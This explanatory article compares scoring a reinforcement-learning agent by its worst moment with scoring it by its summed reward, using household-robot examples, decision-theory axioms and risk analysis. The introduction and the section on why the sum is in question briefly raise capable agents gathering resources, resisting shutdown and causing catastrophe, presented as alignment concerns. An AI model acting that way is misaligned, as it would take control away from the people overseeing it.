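# Scoring an agent by its worst moment or by its total reward

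## What does it mean to score an agent by its worst moment?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a machine, the *agent*, learns how to act from numerical scores. The agent gets a score for each moment of its activity, and its designers need a rule for combining these scores into one. The usual rule is to add them up. Cui and Yu (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective*, describe the field's objective as "almost always" cumulative. A less common rule is to take the lowest score, so one very bad moment gives the agent a low overall score however well it does the rest of the time.

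The two rules can favour opposite behaviour even when applied to the same numbers. This is mostly a technical matter for a weak agent, but for one that can plan far ahead, the choice of rule may affect how much risk it takes and whether it has reason to gather resources or resist being switched off. There seems to be no founding paper on the two rules as rival goals for such agents. The relevant work comes from decision theory, growth economics, control theory, reinforcement learning and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), and most of it addresses narrower problems.

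### The two objectives

An imaginary household robot gets a score from 0 to 10 every hour. Its *state* is a full description of its situation at one moment, including where it stands, how much charge it has, and whether there is a pan on the stove. The *reward*, r(s), is the score it gets in state s. A *history* is the sequence of states and actions from start to end. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the robot does in each state, or after each history.

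The same policy can lead to different histories, because the toddler may or may not wake up. Both objectives deal with this by taking an *expected value*, written E: the average over all the histories that could happen, each weighted by its probability. Under the *additive objective*, the agent maximises

E[ r(s₁) + γ·r(s₂) + γ²·r(s₃) + … ]

where γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later moments. If γ is 0.9, the second hour counts for 90% of the first and the third for 81%. If γ is 1, the formula is a plain sum. Under the *worst-moment objective*, the agent maximises

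E[ min( r(s₁), r(s₂), r(s₃), … ) ]

which is the expected minimum of the rewards, a goal that also appears in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024). (An endless history may have no single lowest reward, only a level that the rewards keep approaching from above. Mathematicians then write "infimum" for "minimum", and nothing important changes.)

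The robot could spend four hours in one of two ways. It could rush through the housework and leave a wet floor that somebody slips on, for hourly rewards of (9, 9, 9, 1), or it could work slowly and safely and get little done, for (4, 4, 4, 4). Rushing gives the larger total, 28 against 16, but working slowly gives the better worst moment, 4 against 1.

Discounting can hide the disagreement but does not remove it. When the accident happens in the last hour, discounting only reduces its weight. If it happens in the first hour instead, so that the rushed day reads (1, 9, 9, 9), the slow day has the larger discounted sum once γ falls below about 0.39. How much a disaster lowers the discounted sum therefore depends on when it happens, while the minimum is 1 wherever the bad hour falls.

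The minimum also leaves out how much better the other moments are. The days (4, 4, 4, 4) and (4, 9, 9, 9) get the same score, though nearly everybody would prefer the second.

The second formula introduces another term, the *running minimum*, which is the lowest reward the agent has received so far. It never rises, and the best action may depend on it. Suppose one hour remains, and the robot can use a method that earns 4 for certain or one that earns 9 or 2 with equal probability. If the running minimum is 3, the certain method leaves the day's score at 3, while the gamble leaves it at 3 or 2, an average of 2.5. If the running minimum is 9, the certain method gives a score of 4 and the gamble averages 5.5. The better choice changes even though the room, the battery and the options are the same. An additive robot would gamble in both cases, because 5.5 is more than 4 regardless of earlier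 rewards.

This is why the definition of a policy has to allow for histories. In *Planning with General Objective Functions*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020) remark that replacing the sum with the minimum forces the agent to look at its full history of rewards. But for the minimum in particular, the agent needs only its present state and one number, the lowest reward so far.

### Three paths, six ways to score them

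Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, illustrate the general point with three paths through a small environment. The first path collects rewards of 1, 3 and 5, the second 4 and 4, and the third 0 and 6. They change only how the rewards on each path are combined.

| Path | Sum | Mean | Highest | Lowest | Second highest | Range (smaller is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
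| 1, 3, 5 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4, 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0, 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The first path ranks first by the sum of rewards and the third by the highest reward. The second ranks first by every other measure, including the lowest reward. So a designer can change what an agent prefers without changing the reward function. Tang and colleagues have this use in mind, because rewards often have a meaning tied to the task and are notoriously hard to rewrite by hand to produce a desired behaviour.

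A toy example like this shows that the rules can disagree, but not how often they do. The disagreement also depends on the example's details. The first path has a larger sum because it is one step longer than the others. The mean and the minimum agree here, but they disagree on the robot's two days, where the rushed day has a mean of 7 and the slow one a mean of 4. The sum in the table is also undiscounted. For any γ below about 0.88, the path (4, 4) has the largest discounted sum as well as the largest minimum. A designer who wanted the steady path in this environment could therefore get it with an ordinary discounted sum instead of a minimum.

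Tang and colleagues also define a discounted minimum, the lowest of r₁, γ·r₂, γ²·r₃ and so on. With γ at 0.9, a steady day of (4, 4, 4, 4) scores about 2.9, because the discount shrinks the last hour's 4 the most. Discounting makes a late moment matter less in a sum, but in a minimum of positive rewards it makes a late moment look worse and so more likely to set the score. When rewards are negative, it makes late harms look milder. The plain minimum has neither problem, which is why the worst-moment objective has no discount factor. Tang and colleagues use the plain minimum when they train agents to land a simulated spacecraft.

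### Four things "worst" can range over

People in neighbouring fields also talk about worst cases, and they often take the worst of something else.

In the worst-moment objective, "worst" ranges over the moments of one history. It is the lowest hourly score in the robot's day.

The minimum can also be taken over chance outcomes, which picks out the unluckiest day a policy could produce. Confusing this with the worst moment leads to mistakes about which policy an agent will choose. A worst-moment agent takes the minimum over the moments in each day, then averages those minimums over chance. Suppose a bold policy gives (9, 9, 9, 9) on half of all days and (9, 9, 9, 1) on the other half, while a cautious policy always gives (4, 4, 4, 4). The bold policy's expected minimum is the average of 9 and 1, which is 5, so a worst-moment agent picks it over the cautious policy's 4. An agent that judged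 policies by their unluckiest day would compare 1 with 4 and pick the cautious one.

A third possibility is to score the agent by its result in the worst environment. The designer may not know which house the robot will end up in, or even how likely each house is, so the robot looks for a policy that does tolerably well in the least favourable house.

Last, "worst" can refer to the worst of several candidate goals, when nobody is sure what the owner wants. *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests scoring each policy by its expected score under the goal it serves least well, then choosing the policy that scores highest. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines a similar rule, MaxMin, over several reward functions. Each of those reward functions still produces a discounted sum over time, so an agent can consider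 the worst case across goals while still adding up rewards across moments.

Even with the right sense of "worst", it matters whether the minimum or the average is taken first. Suppose one bad hour is certain to happen each day, and it is equally likely to be any of the four. Every day then has three rewards of 9 and one of 1, so the expected minimum is 1. But the expected reward in each hour is 7, so the minimum of the four expectations is 7. A designer who averaged first would conclude that the policy never has a bad moment, when it has one every day. With a sum, the order makes no difference because the average of the totals equals the total of the averages, which may be why the mistake is easy to make. Tang and colleagues report that an early method for maximising the *highest* reward made this swap and ended up optimising a different quantity.

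### Where people already use the rule

Scoring by the minimum reward is an old idea in the mathematics of sequential decisions. Furukawa and Iwamoto classified dynamic-programming problems, which are solved by breaking a long decision into stages. They list "minimum" reward systems alongside additive and multiplicative ones, though only for problems that don't involve chance.

Collision avoidance is the most natural application. Wang and colleagues propose scoring a self-driving car −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and maximising the minimum score. But if the drive ends at the first crash, this example doesn't distinguish the two objectives, because the sum and the minimum are both −1 with a crash and both 0 without one. The objectives differ once the car also receives a reward for making progress, because enough progress can outweigh a crash in the sum, while the minimum stays at −1.

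Control engineers have a more developed version, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It computes the *safe set*, the states from which some policy can keep the reward above a chosen threshold forever. A car heading at motorway speed for a wall five metres away is outside the set, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies the idea to road vehicles over a limited period. Lengthening that period can shrink the set but never enlarge it, because the car has more time in which to crash. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) assigns each state a value that captures the worst safety violation on the path ahead. Where some violation is unavoidable, the agent tries to keep the worst one as small as possible. Neither system uses only the minimum. In *Safe Score Matching*, for instance, the agent maximises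 an ordinary reward wherever it can stay safe.

Scoring by the minimum suits network routing because a message crosses several links and the slowest one sets the rate of the whole route, however fast the others are. Cui and Yu test their method on two such routing problems, where links take the place of moments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-flow Routing in Heterogeneous Wireless Networks* (2025) uses both rules. Each agent tries to raise the bottleneck rate of its own route, while the overall aim is to maximize the sum of rates across all routes.

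A similar choice arises in ethics. The philosopher John Rawls argued for judging the basic arrangements of a society by how the worst-off group fares, a principle that many writers call *maximin*. The economist John Harsanyi defended the sum, with a theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In both cases the quantities belong to different people. Maximin is appealing partly because one person's gain does not compensate another for a loss, but it is much less clear that the same holds between two hours of one robot's operation.

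### Why the sum is in question

The best-known defence of the sum is the *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. It holds that maximising the expected total of a single reward signal captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out the exact conditions that preferences must meet for a summed reward to express them, but neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the hypothesis among their field's unexamined assumptions. They ask researchers to notice which goals it excludes and to stay open to other ways of describing an agent's goals, without rejecting the hypothesis itself.

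Alignment researchers also worry about what a very capable agent will do if it can always raise its score. It can always raise a sum of positive rewards, because each additional good hour adds to the total. Making a history longer never raises its lowest reward, so the worst-moment rule has an obvious appeal.

Much of the published warning, however, applies to both rules. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed score on outcomes will tend to bring about a catastrophe. An outcome in their model can be an entire history, so the lowest reward in a history and the total reward are both scores on outcomes. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a research project on agents that don't maximise. In the simplest design, the agent tries to bring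 the expected value of some variable to a set target. A worst-moment agent still maximises, so if it is any safer than an additive one, the reason must be that it maximises the lowest reward rather than the total.

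## Is it rational to care only about the worst moment?

Caring only about the worst moment is rational by the usual standard in decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set that standard in the 1940s with a short list of conditions, or *axioms*, on preferences between gambles. An agent satisfies the axioms exactly when it acts as if it gives every outcome a number, its *utility*, and picks the gamble with the highest average utility.

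Bowling and colleagues state the four axioms for gambles over whole histories. *Completeness* requires the agent to rank any two gambles, though it may rank them as equally good. *Transitivity* requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. *Independence* requires the agent to keep its preference between two gambles when each is mixed with the same third gamble at the same odds. For example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate. *Continuity* requires that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is as good as B.

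These axioms don't specify what an outcome is or how utility depends on it, so we can treat a whole history as an outcome and its lowest reward as its utility. A worst-moment agent then maximises expected utility, and so satisfies all four axioms. This includes continuity, the one that looks doubtful. Suppose three robot days have lowest rewards of 9, 4 and 1. A gamble that gives the best day with probability p and the worst day otherwise has an expected minimum of 9p + 1(1 − p). This equals 4 when p is 3/8, so at that probability the agent is indifferent between the gamble and the middle day, as continuity requires.

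An agent that judged policies by their worst possible day would fail this test. It would score any gamble between the best and worst days at 1, however small the chance of the worst day, so no such gamble would match the day worth 4. Complaints that worst-case reasoning is irrational are often about this kind of agent, and they don't apply to the expected minimum.

The four axioms even allow a worst-moment agent to add up rewards, provided that each reward may depend on the whole past. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the change in utility at that step. On a day of (9, 4, 6, 1), the new rewards are 9, −5, 0 and −3, because the running minimum starts at 9, falls to 4, stays there, and then falls to 1. They add up to 1, the day's lowest reward. Unlike the original rewards, they depend on earlier hours as well as the current one. The third hour, for example, was originally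 worth 6 but contributes 0 because a worse hour came before it.

### What exploitation arguments can settle

AI safety researchers have often argued that capable AI systems will maximise expected utility because other agents could otherwise exploit them. An agent is exploitable in this sense if it would accept each trade in a series that guarantees it a loss overall. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and end up with what it started with but less money.

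In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects this argument. Philosophers have exploitation arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but none for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some bad outcome, and will still pay the penny when the risk is 0.01% or smaller. This agent doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss, though its behavior may look foolish.

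Even if the argument worked, it would not favour the sum over the minimum. Both objectives satisfy the axioms, so neither exposes the agent to these trades. Bales also notes that any behaviour can be modelled as maximising some expected utility, so we can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximises expected utility.

A worst-moment agent can be exploited if it forgets its past. Take the earlier choice between a certain 4 and an even gamble on 9 or 2, and suppose that the hour before it is certain to bring a 3. Before that hour, the robot prefers the safe method, so it would pay a small fee to switch from the gamble. Once the hour is over, a robot that considers only the time remaining prefers the gamble and pays a second fee to switch back, which leaves it with its original gamble and two fees poorer. A robot that remembers the 3 turns down the second trade.

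The forgetful robot violates what Bowling and colleagues call *sequential consistency*, the requirement that an agent's preferences about how to continue a history not change merely because that history has become certain. They regard this requirement as much harder to reject than independence, which implies it.

A real system may not lose much by being exploitable. Bales points out that company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet they survive in ruthless markets. The flaw does harm only if somebody knows about it and can exploit it. Also, no axiom protects a system from a swindler who lies.

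### The proof by two pasts

The worst-moment objective gives up independence between moments. This differs from the independence axiom above, which concerns mutually exclusive outcomes, such as a coin landing heads or tails. The moments of a history all happen, and how much one matters may depend on the others.

Suppose the robot earned a reward of 2 in its first hour and can now enter state x, worth 3, or state y, worth 9. Its lowest reward is 2 either way, so the two futures tie. If it had earned 8 in the first hour instead, its lowest reward would be 3 with x and 8 with y, so y would be better.

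A designer might hope to get both rankings from a sum by choosing new rewards. Call the new reward ρ, and let it be any function of the current state. Let a and b be the first-hour states that were worth 2 and 8. The tie after a requires

ρ(a) + γ·ρ(x) = ρ(a) + γ·ρ(y)

and therefore ρ(x) = ρ(y), as long as γ is above 0. The preference after b requires

ρ(b) + γ·ρ(x) < ρ(b) + γ·ρ(y)

and therefore ρ(x) < ρ(y). Both cannot be true, so no such reward exists. (If γ is 0, the second hour doesn't count at all, and the preference after b disappears.)

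The proof doesn't require an exact tie. Under a sum, the advantage of y over x is γ·(ρ(y) − ρ(x)), whatever the first value was. Under the minimum, the advantage is 0 if the first value was 2 and 5 if it was 8. A reward on the current state cannot reproduce this change in advantage, even roughly, unless the designer adds the running minimum to the state.

Without chance, though, a bad past can turn a preference into a tie but can't reverse it. The past only caps the score, and capping two numbers at the same level never swaps their order. A robot that ignored its past and always chose the future with the best worst moment would therefore never choose wrongly. A designer could produce the same behaviour with a sum of rewards by working out the best policy first, then giving 0 for each action that follows it and −1 for any other. This is little help in practice, because the designer has to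 solve the problem before writing the rewards, but it shows that, without chance, the two objectives can lead to the same choices while ranking the alternatives differently. With chance, a worse past can reverse the choice itself, as it did in the robot's last-hour gamble.

### Axioms that lead to a sum

If the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't require a sum, some further assumption must, and economists were the first to look for it. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) showed that a few simple postulates about preferences over endless programmes of consumption imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. In *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) fixed some technical problems in the theory and identified the two assumptions that express its intuitive content.

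One assumption is *stationarity*. If two programmes begin with the same moment, dropping that moment and moving everything else forward doesn't change how the agent ranks them. If α is the shared first moment, then αx is at least as good as αy exactly when x is at least as good as y. The other assumption is *initial-tradeoff independence*, under which the ranking of two options for today and tomorrow doesn't depend on what comes afterwards, as long as it is the same for both. These two assumptions and some technical conditions all hold exactly when the agent maximises a discounted sum of utilities.

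Scoring by the minimum violates both stationarity and the tradeoff condition. The example with two pasts breaks stationarity, because putting a 2 in front of the futures worth 3 and 9 makes them tie. The tradeoff condition fails when one agent's first two hours are worth 2 and 9 and another's are worth 4 and 4. The second start is better if only 9s follow, but the two tie if a 1 follows.

Scoring by the minimum also violates one of Bleichrodt and colleagues' technical conditions, that a sufficiently remote future should not affect preferences much. An endless run of 5s has a higher minimum than an endless run of 4s. But a million 5s followed by endless 4s scores the same as 4s from the start, and so would any longer run of 5s that ended the same way.

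Another of Koopmans's postulates, *sensitivity*, supports using the minimum. It requires that some change to the first moment alone should make a difference. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* interprets this ethically, treating each moment as a generation, so that a planner must not starve the first generation to buy a tiny permanent gain for all the others. In an endless undiscounted sum, the gains would eventually outweigh any loss. Discounting prevents this, but only by giving later generations less weight, and HET Website presents the planner as having to choose between these two faults. The minimum avoids both, because starving any generation lowers the score and no generation has less weight because of its date. But a planner who uses it gives up stationarity and has no reason to improve the lives of generations that are already better off than the worst.

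Bowling and colleagues found the corresponding assumption for reinforcement learning. They call it *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t be a single step, A and B two possible continuations, and t·A the history in which t comes first and A follows. In terms of utility, the axiom requires

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)·(u(A) − u(B))

so that putting the same step in front of two continuations multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor. They state it as indifference between two gambles, which avoids assuming a utility in advance. When γ(t) is 1, the agent faces two equally likely continuations and doesn't care which of them the extra step delays. Their theorem is that an agent satisfies this axiom and the earlier four if and only if its utility has the form u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h), an ordinary sum of rewards with a discount that may vary from step to step.

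The varying discount does not offer a way round the proof by two pasts, because no single discount at a given step works for every pair of futures. A designer could set the discount to 0 after a reward of 2, so that the futures worth 3 and 9 would tie, and keep it positive after an 8. But with futures worth 1 and 3, the minimum after a 2 is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. The difference of 2 between the futures has become a difference of 1, so γ(t) would have to be ½ at that step instead of 0.

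Bowling and colleagues also relate their axiom to an earlier one by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, which says that A is at least as good as B exactly when t·A is at least as good as t·B. Given the first four axioms, the two are equivalent if discounts above 1 are allowed. The earlier axiom is Koopmans's stationarity applied to gambles. Two fields with different purposes have therefore arrived at nearly the same requirement, and the minimum fails it in the same way in both.

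### Tasks that no reward on the current state expresses

The minimum is one of several exceptions. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a designer can convey through a *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the current step. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of fixed-length histories. For each type, they proved that no Markov reward can express some of the tasks.

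One of their examples is the instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. No reward on positions and moves makes these four better than every other policy, because whether a step left is acceptable depends on what the agent does elsewhere.

A smaller example shows why. An agent visits two states once each, has two actions, and must use a different action in each state. Suppose the two policies that do this, "first action, then second" and "second, then first", both earn the highest possible total. Together, they collect the reward for each action in each state exactly once. The two forbidden policies, which repeat an action, also do this together, so their combined total is the same. Neither can exceed the highest total, so both must equal it. No reward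 can therefore make only the two correct policies optimal.

Ranking two-hour histories by their lowest reward is another task of this sort, and the proof by two pasts shows that no Markov reward expresses it. To test how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, using small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, a Markov reward could express only some of the sets, and the proportion fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Randomly drawn tasks may not resemble the tasks people want done, so these results are only weak evidence of how often a designer would run into the problem.

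They also show that an efficient algorithm can decide whether a task in a finite environment has a suitable reward, and construct one if it does. But a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may be unable to find a suitable reward. Bowling and colleagues read the two-action example as a violation of their time axiom, and note that enlarging the state can fix it.

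### Should moments be separable?

None of these theorems shows that an agent *ought* to value moments separately. They show what follows if it does.

The best reason to accept separability, the principle that the ranking of possible futures shouldn't depend on the past, is that the past is over. A robot that broke a vase at nine o'clock can still spend the afternoon doing useful work or sitting in a corner, and the broken vase seems irrelevant to which is better. But if we score the robot by its worst moment, and breaking the vase scored low enough, the two afternoons tie. Separability rules this out. It also implies that two robots in the same room with the same options have the same reasons to act, even if only one of them broke a vase that morning.

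The sum probably became standard more because it is convenient than because of this argument. Becker and Boyd, in a survey of economic models, write that additive utility came to dominate because it simplifies the mathematics, while economists set aside the question of whether it is plausible. The models they survey use *recursive utility*, which combines the present with a single number for the whole future, though not necessarily by adding them. The minimum is also recursive, since the lowest reward in a history is the lower of the first reward and the lowest reward in the rest, so dropping the sum doesn't mean giving up all structure across time.

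Several economists have disliked separability from the start. *Myopic Separability* names Irving Fisher, John Hicks and Robert Lucas among them, and cites a very strong case against it that Prelec and Loewenstein made in 1991 using laboratory and other empirical work. This kind of evidence is about how people choose, and it is weaker evidence about how an artificial agent should choose, because people make some choices they later regard as mistakes.

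Some tasks give a more direct reason to care only about the worst moment. Suppose the robot has to keep a vaccine cold, and one warm hour ruins it. After that hour, keeping the vaccine cold has no further value, so the robot should be indifferent between guarding the refrigerator and leaving the door open. This tie looked odd in the case of the vase, but it is correct here because each cold hour has value only if all the other hours are cold too.

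Whether separability is reasonable depends on the task more than on any general idea of rationality. Scoring an agent by its worst moment makes sense when one failure destroys the value of everything else. Most of a household robot's work isn't like that, and after most bad hours the robot can still do something useful.

### Can good moments make up for a terrible one?

When the bad moments contain suffering, the dispute about separability becomes partly a moral one. In a plain sum, enough good moments can always outweigh a bad one. For example, a thousand moments worth 1 each cancel out a moment worth −1,000.

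With discounting, whether good moments can make up for a harm depends on when the harm happens. If γ is 0.99 and no reward is above 1, all the moments after the first are worth at most 99 in total, which can't make up for a first moment of −1,000. If the same harm comes more than about 230 moments later, good moments can make up for it, because the discount has shrunk the harm and good moments have had time to build up beforehand. Probably nobody's moral view about suffering depends on timing in this way.

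People accept a painful operation for the sake of decades of health, and most would think it strange to refuse, which suggests that later benefits can compensate for pain. A worst-moment agent would refuse the operation if the alternative was a long life of constant mild discomfort that never became as bad as the operation. Those who reject compensation can answer that an operation isn't terrible enough to test their view, which is that later happiness does nothing to lessen extreme suffering. Rawls's concern with separate people can matter too, since the person who slips on the robot's wet floor may not be the one who enjoys the clean kitchen.

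*The weight of suffering* (2022) argues more formally that some suffering is so deep that no amount of well-being can compensate for it, though its argument is about populations rather than moments. Its premises are, roughly, that some terrible lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones, and that adding good lives makes an outcome worse if enough lives not worth living are added with them. So adding any number of good lives together with enough slightly bad ones makes the outcome worse. Replacing the slightly bad lives with the terrible ones makes it worse still, so the good lives do not compensate for the terrible ones.

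This supports the minimum less than it might seem to. The replacement step assumes that replacing one group with a worse one makes the whole outcome worse regardless of who else exists, which is itself a kind of separability. The minimum violates this assumption, because if someone else is already worse off than everyone in both groups, the replacement leaves the lowest score unchanged.

Scoring by the minimum also goes much further than the argument's conclusion. One can believe that nothing makes up for torture and still think that good hours make up for a dull one. But a day of (5, 5, 5, 5) scores higher than (4, 9, 9, 9) under the minimum, though nothing terrible happens in either. A more awkward result for anyone mainly concerned with suffering is that a second terrible hour doesn't lower the score if it is no worse than the first, so (1, 9, 9, 9) and (1, 1, 1, 9) score the same. A refinement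 called *leximin* separates them by comparing the second-worst moments, then the third-worst, and so on.

Finally, the expected minimum lets good outcomes make up for bad ones across possible days, but not across the hours of a single day. Three hours of 9 cannot make up for an hour of 1 on the same day. Yet the robot is indifferent between a certain day of 4s and a gamble with a 3/8 chance of a day that never falls below 9 and a 5/8 chance of a day that falls to 1. These preferences are consistent, but someone who chose the rule because they believed nothing can make up for a terrible moment would still have to explain why the chance of a better day can.

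## How does a worst-moment agent treat risk?

A worst-moment agent is less cautious than it sounds, because it takes the lowest reward in each possible run and averages these, weighted by how likely each run is. Other objectives that contain a minimum treat chance differently, and it is easy to write down one such objective while meaning another.

### Where the average goes

Suppose the robot earns 1 this hour, and the lowest reward in the rest of its day will be 4 or 0 with equal probability. The day's lowest reward is then 1 or 0, so the expected minimum is 0.5.

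A designer might try to get this number by adapting the Bellman equation, which gives a state's value in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. For a sum, the equation adds the present reward to the expected value of the future. Putting a minimum in place of the addition gives

V(s) = min( r(s), E[ V(s′) ] )

where s′ is the next state. The future is worth 2 on average, so this formula gives 1, twice the right answer. It lets the 4 make up for the 0 before it looks at the present hour, although the 1 already earned means that no day can score more than 1. The error can change a choice. If the robot could have a future whose lowest reward was certain to be 0.9, the expected minimum would favour it by 0.9 to 0.5, while the formula would favour the gamble by 1 to 0.9.

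We can call this formula the *stepwise minimum*. An example with a slightly longer day shows how it differs from three other objectives. The robot earns 4 in the first hour, and its earnings in the next two hours depend on a coin flip. It earns 8 and then 6 if the coin lands heads, or 0 and then 10 if it lands tails.

| Objective | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guaranteed minimum (worst moment, worst luck) | lowest reward on either day | 0 |
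| Expected minimum | average of 4 and 0 | 2 |
| Stepwise minimum | lower of 4 and the average of 6 and 0 | 3 |
| Lowest expected reward | lowest of 4, 4 and 8 | 4 |

For any policy, the four values follow this order, though some may be equal, because averaging good luck with bad before taking a minimum never lowers the result. If nothing depends on chance, all four are equal. Replacing the minimum with a sum would make the last three rows all equal 16.

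### Planning for the worst luck

An agent scored by its total reward can still plan for the worst luck. On the day above, the total is 18 with heads and 14 with tails, and an agent that planned this way would count only the 14. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a criterion of this kind, under which the agent minimises its worst-case total discounted cost. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies a later version called Worst Path, which maximises the smallest total reward a policy could produce.

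*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces an example of Heger's with two policies. One has an expected total of 311 + 2γ but could earn as little as 44 + 2γ. The other always earns 310 + 2γ. An additive agent takes the riskier policy for one extra point on average, and Heger's agent takes the other. A worst-moment agent would be indifferent because the lowest reward is 2 under either policy. The first step always gives at least 44, and the second gives 2, which appears in the totals as 2γ.

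An agent that plans for the worst luck ignores how unlikely a disaster is, whether it scores a day by its total or by its lowest reward. García and Fernández report that when Gaskett tested Heger's learning method in a simulated world with a cliff and random movements, it was extremely pessimistic, which can do more harm than good. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Mihatsch and Neuneier call the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive". Heger also suggested a milder version that ignores bad outcomes less likely than a chosen threshold.

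The expected minimum weights disasters by their probability. If a day's worst moment would otherwise be a 9, a one-in-a-billion chance of a 0 lowers the expected minimum by only nine billionths.

### Neutral about the worst moment

A worst-moment agent is risk-neutral about the lowest reward in a history. For example, it is indifferent between a day whose lowest reward is certain to be 5 and an even chance of a day whose lowest reward is 0 or one whose lowest reward is 10.

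Many people would take the certain 5, and some philosophers think this preference can be rational even when the numbers measure everything that matters. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one reserve she will certainly see 49, and at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49, yet it seems reasonable for her to choose the 49.

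Pettigrew uses Lara Buchak's theory of *risk-weighted expected utility*, which gives worse outcomes extra weight. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by R(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. If R(p) = p^1.5, an even chance of improvement gets a weight of about 0.35, and the gamble is worth about 35 birds. If the robot applied the same function to its lowest rewards, it would value an even chance of 0 or 10 at about 3.5, so it would prefer the certain 5.

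Buchak's theory gives up the independence axiom. A designer who wants to keep it can make the robot cautious by taking the square root of every reward, so that a gain from 5 to 10 counts for less than a gain from 0 to 5. The robot then values the gamble as much as a guaranteed reward of 2.5.

Taking square roots of the rewards to change an additive agent's attitude to risk also changes its attitude to uneven days, even when no chance is involved. The agent at first prefers a two-hour day with rewards of (9, 0) to one with (4, 4), because the totals are 9 and 8. After the square roots, the totals are 3 and 4, so it prefers (4, 4). For a worst-moment agent, the square roots affect only how it gambles, because they never change which reward is lowest or which of two days has the higher minimum.

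### Why the past changes the next gamble

The agent is risk-neutral only about the lowest reward in a whole history, and it is often risk-averse about the reward in any single hour. Suppose the robot gets 6 in each of its first three hours, and in the last hour it can choose a certain 5 or an even chance of 0 or 10. The certain option gives a minimum of 5, while the gamble gives a minimum of 0 or 6, which averages 3, so the agent chooses the certain 5.

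In general, if the lowest reward elsewhere in the history is m, a reward of x in this hour makes the score min(m, x). The score rises with x up to m, and any reward beyond that adds nothing to the score. The robot is therefore risk-averse about gambles whose outcomes fall on both sides of m. When every outcome is below m, it is risk-neutral, and when every outcome is above m, it doesn't care which one it gets.

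*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* gives a two-step example. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent can't influence it. The agent then chooses between a safe action that gives a reward of 0 and a risky one that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

After a first reward of 1, the safe action lowers the minimum to 0, while the risky action gives an expected minimum of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. After a first reward of −1, the safe action leaves the minimum at −1, while the risky action gives an expected minimum of −1.1, because a win can't raise the minimum. The best policy therefore takes the risky action only after a 1, for an expected minimum of −0.15. The two actions have the same expected minimum when the first reward is 2/9.

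Cui and Yu's recursive method ignores the first reward, plays safe in both cases and scores −0.5. This score makes forgetting the first reward look more harmful than it is. The method's computed values suggest that it counts the end of the task as a 0, which caps the last reward at 0, so it ignores anything higher that the risky action could win. An agent with no memory that always gambled would score −0.2, only 0.05 below the best policy.

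A low reward in the past also makes later choices matter less. In the example, choosing correctly is worth 0.7 after a reward of 1 but only 0.1 after a reward of −1. Once the robot has received the lowest reward its scale allows, all later gambles score the same.

### Bad luck all at once

A worst-moment agent prefers bad outcomes to occur together rather than independently. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compares a single coin toss that sets every period's consumption to 1 or 0 with a separate toss for each period. The expected total is the same, so an additive agent is indifferent. But over four periods, the expected minimum is 1/2 with the single toss and 1/16 with separate tosses, because the minimum is 1 only if all four tosses come up 1.

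Economists usually expect people to have the opposite preference. Van den Heuvel (2008), in *Temporal Risk Aversion and Asset Prices*, calls the additive agent's indifference a strong assumption, because a consumer may well find lasting shocks worse than fluctuations that are unrelated across periods. Stanca calls a dislike of lasting risks *correlation aversion* and cites experimental evidence for a similar taste for hedging over time.

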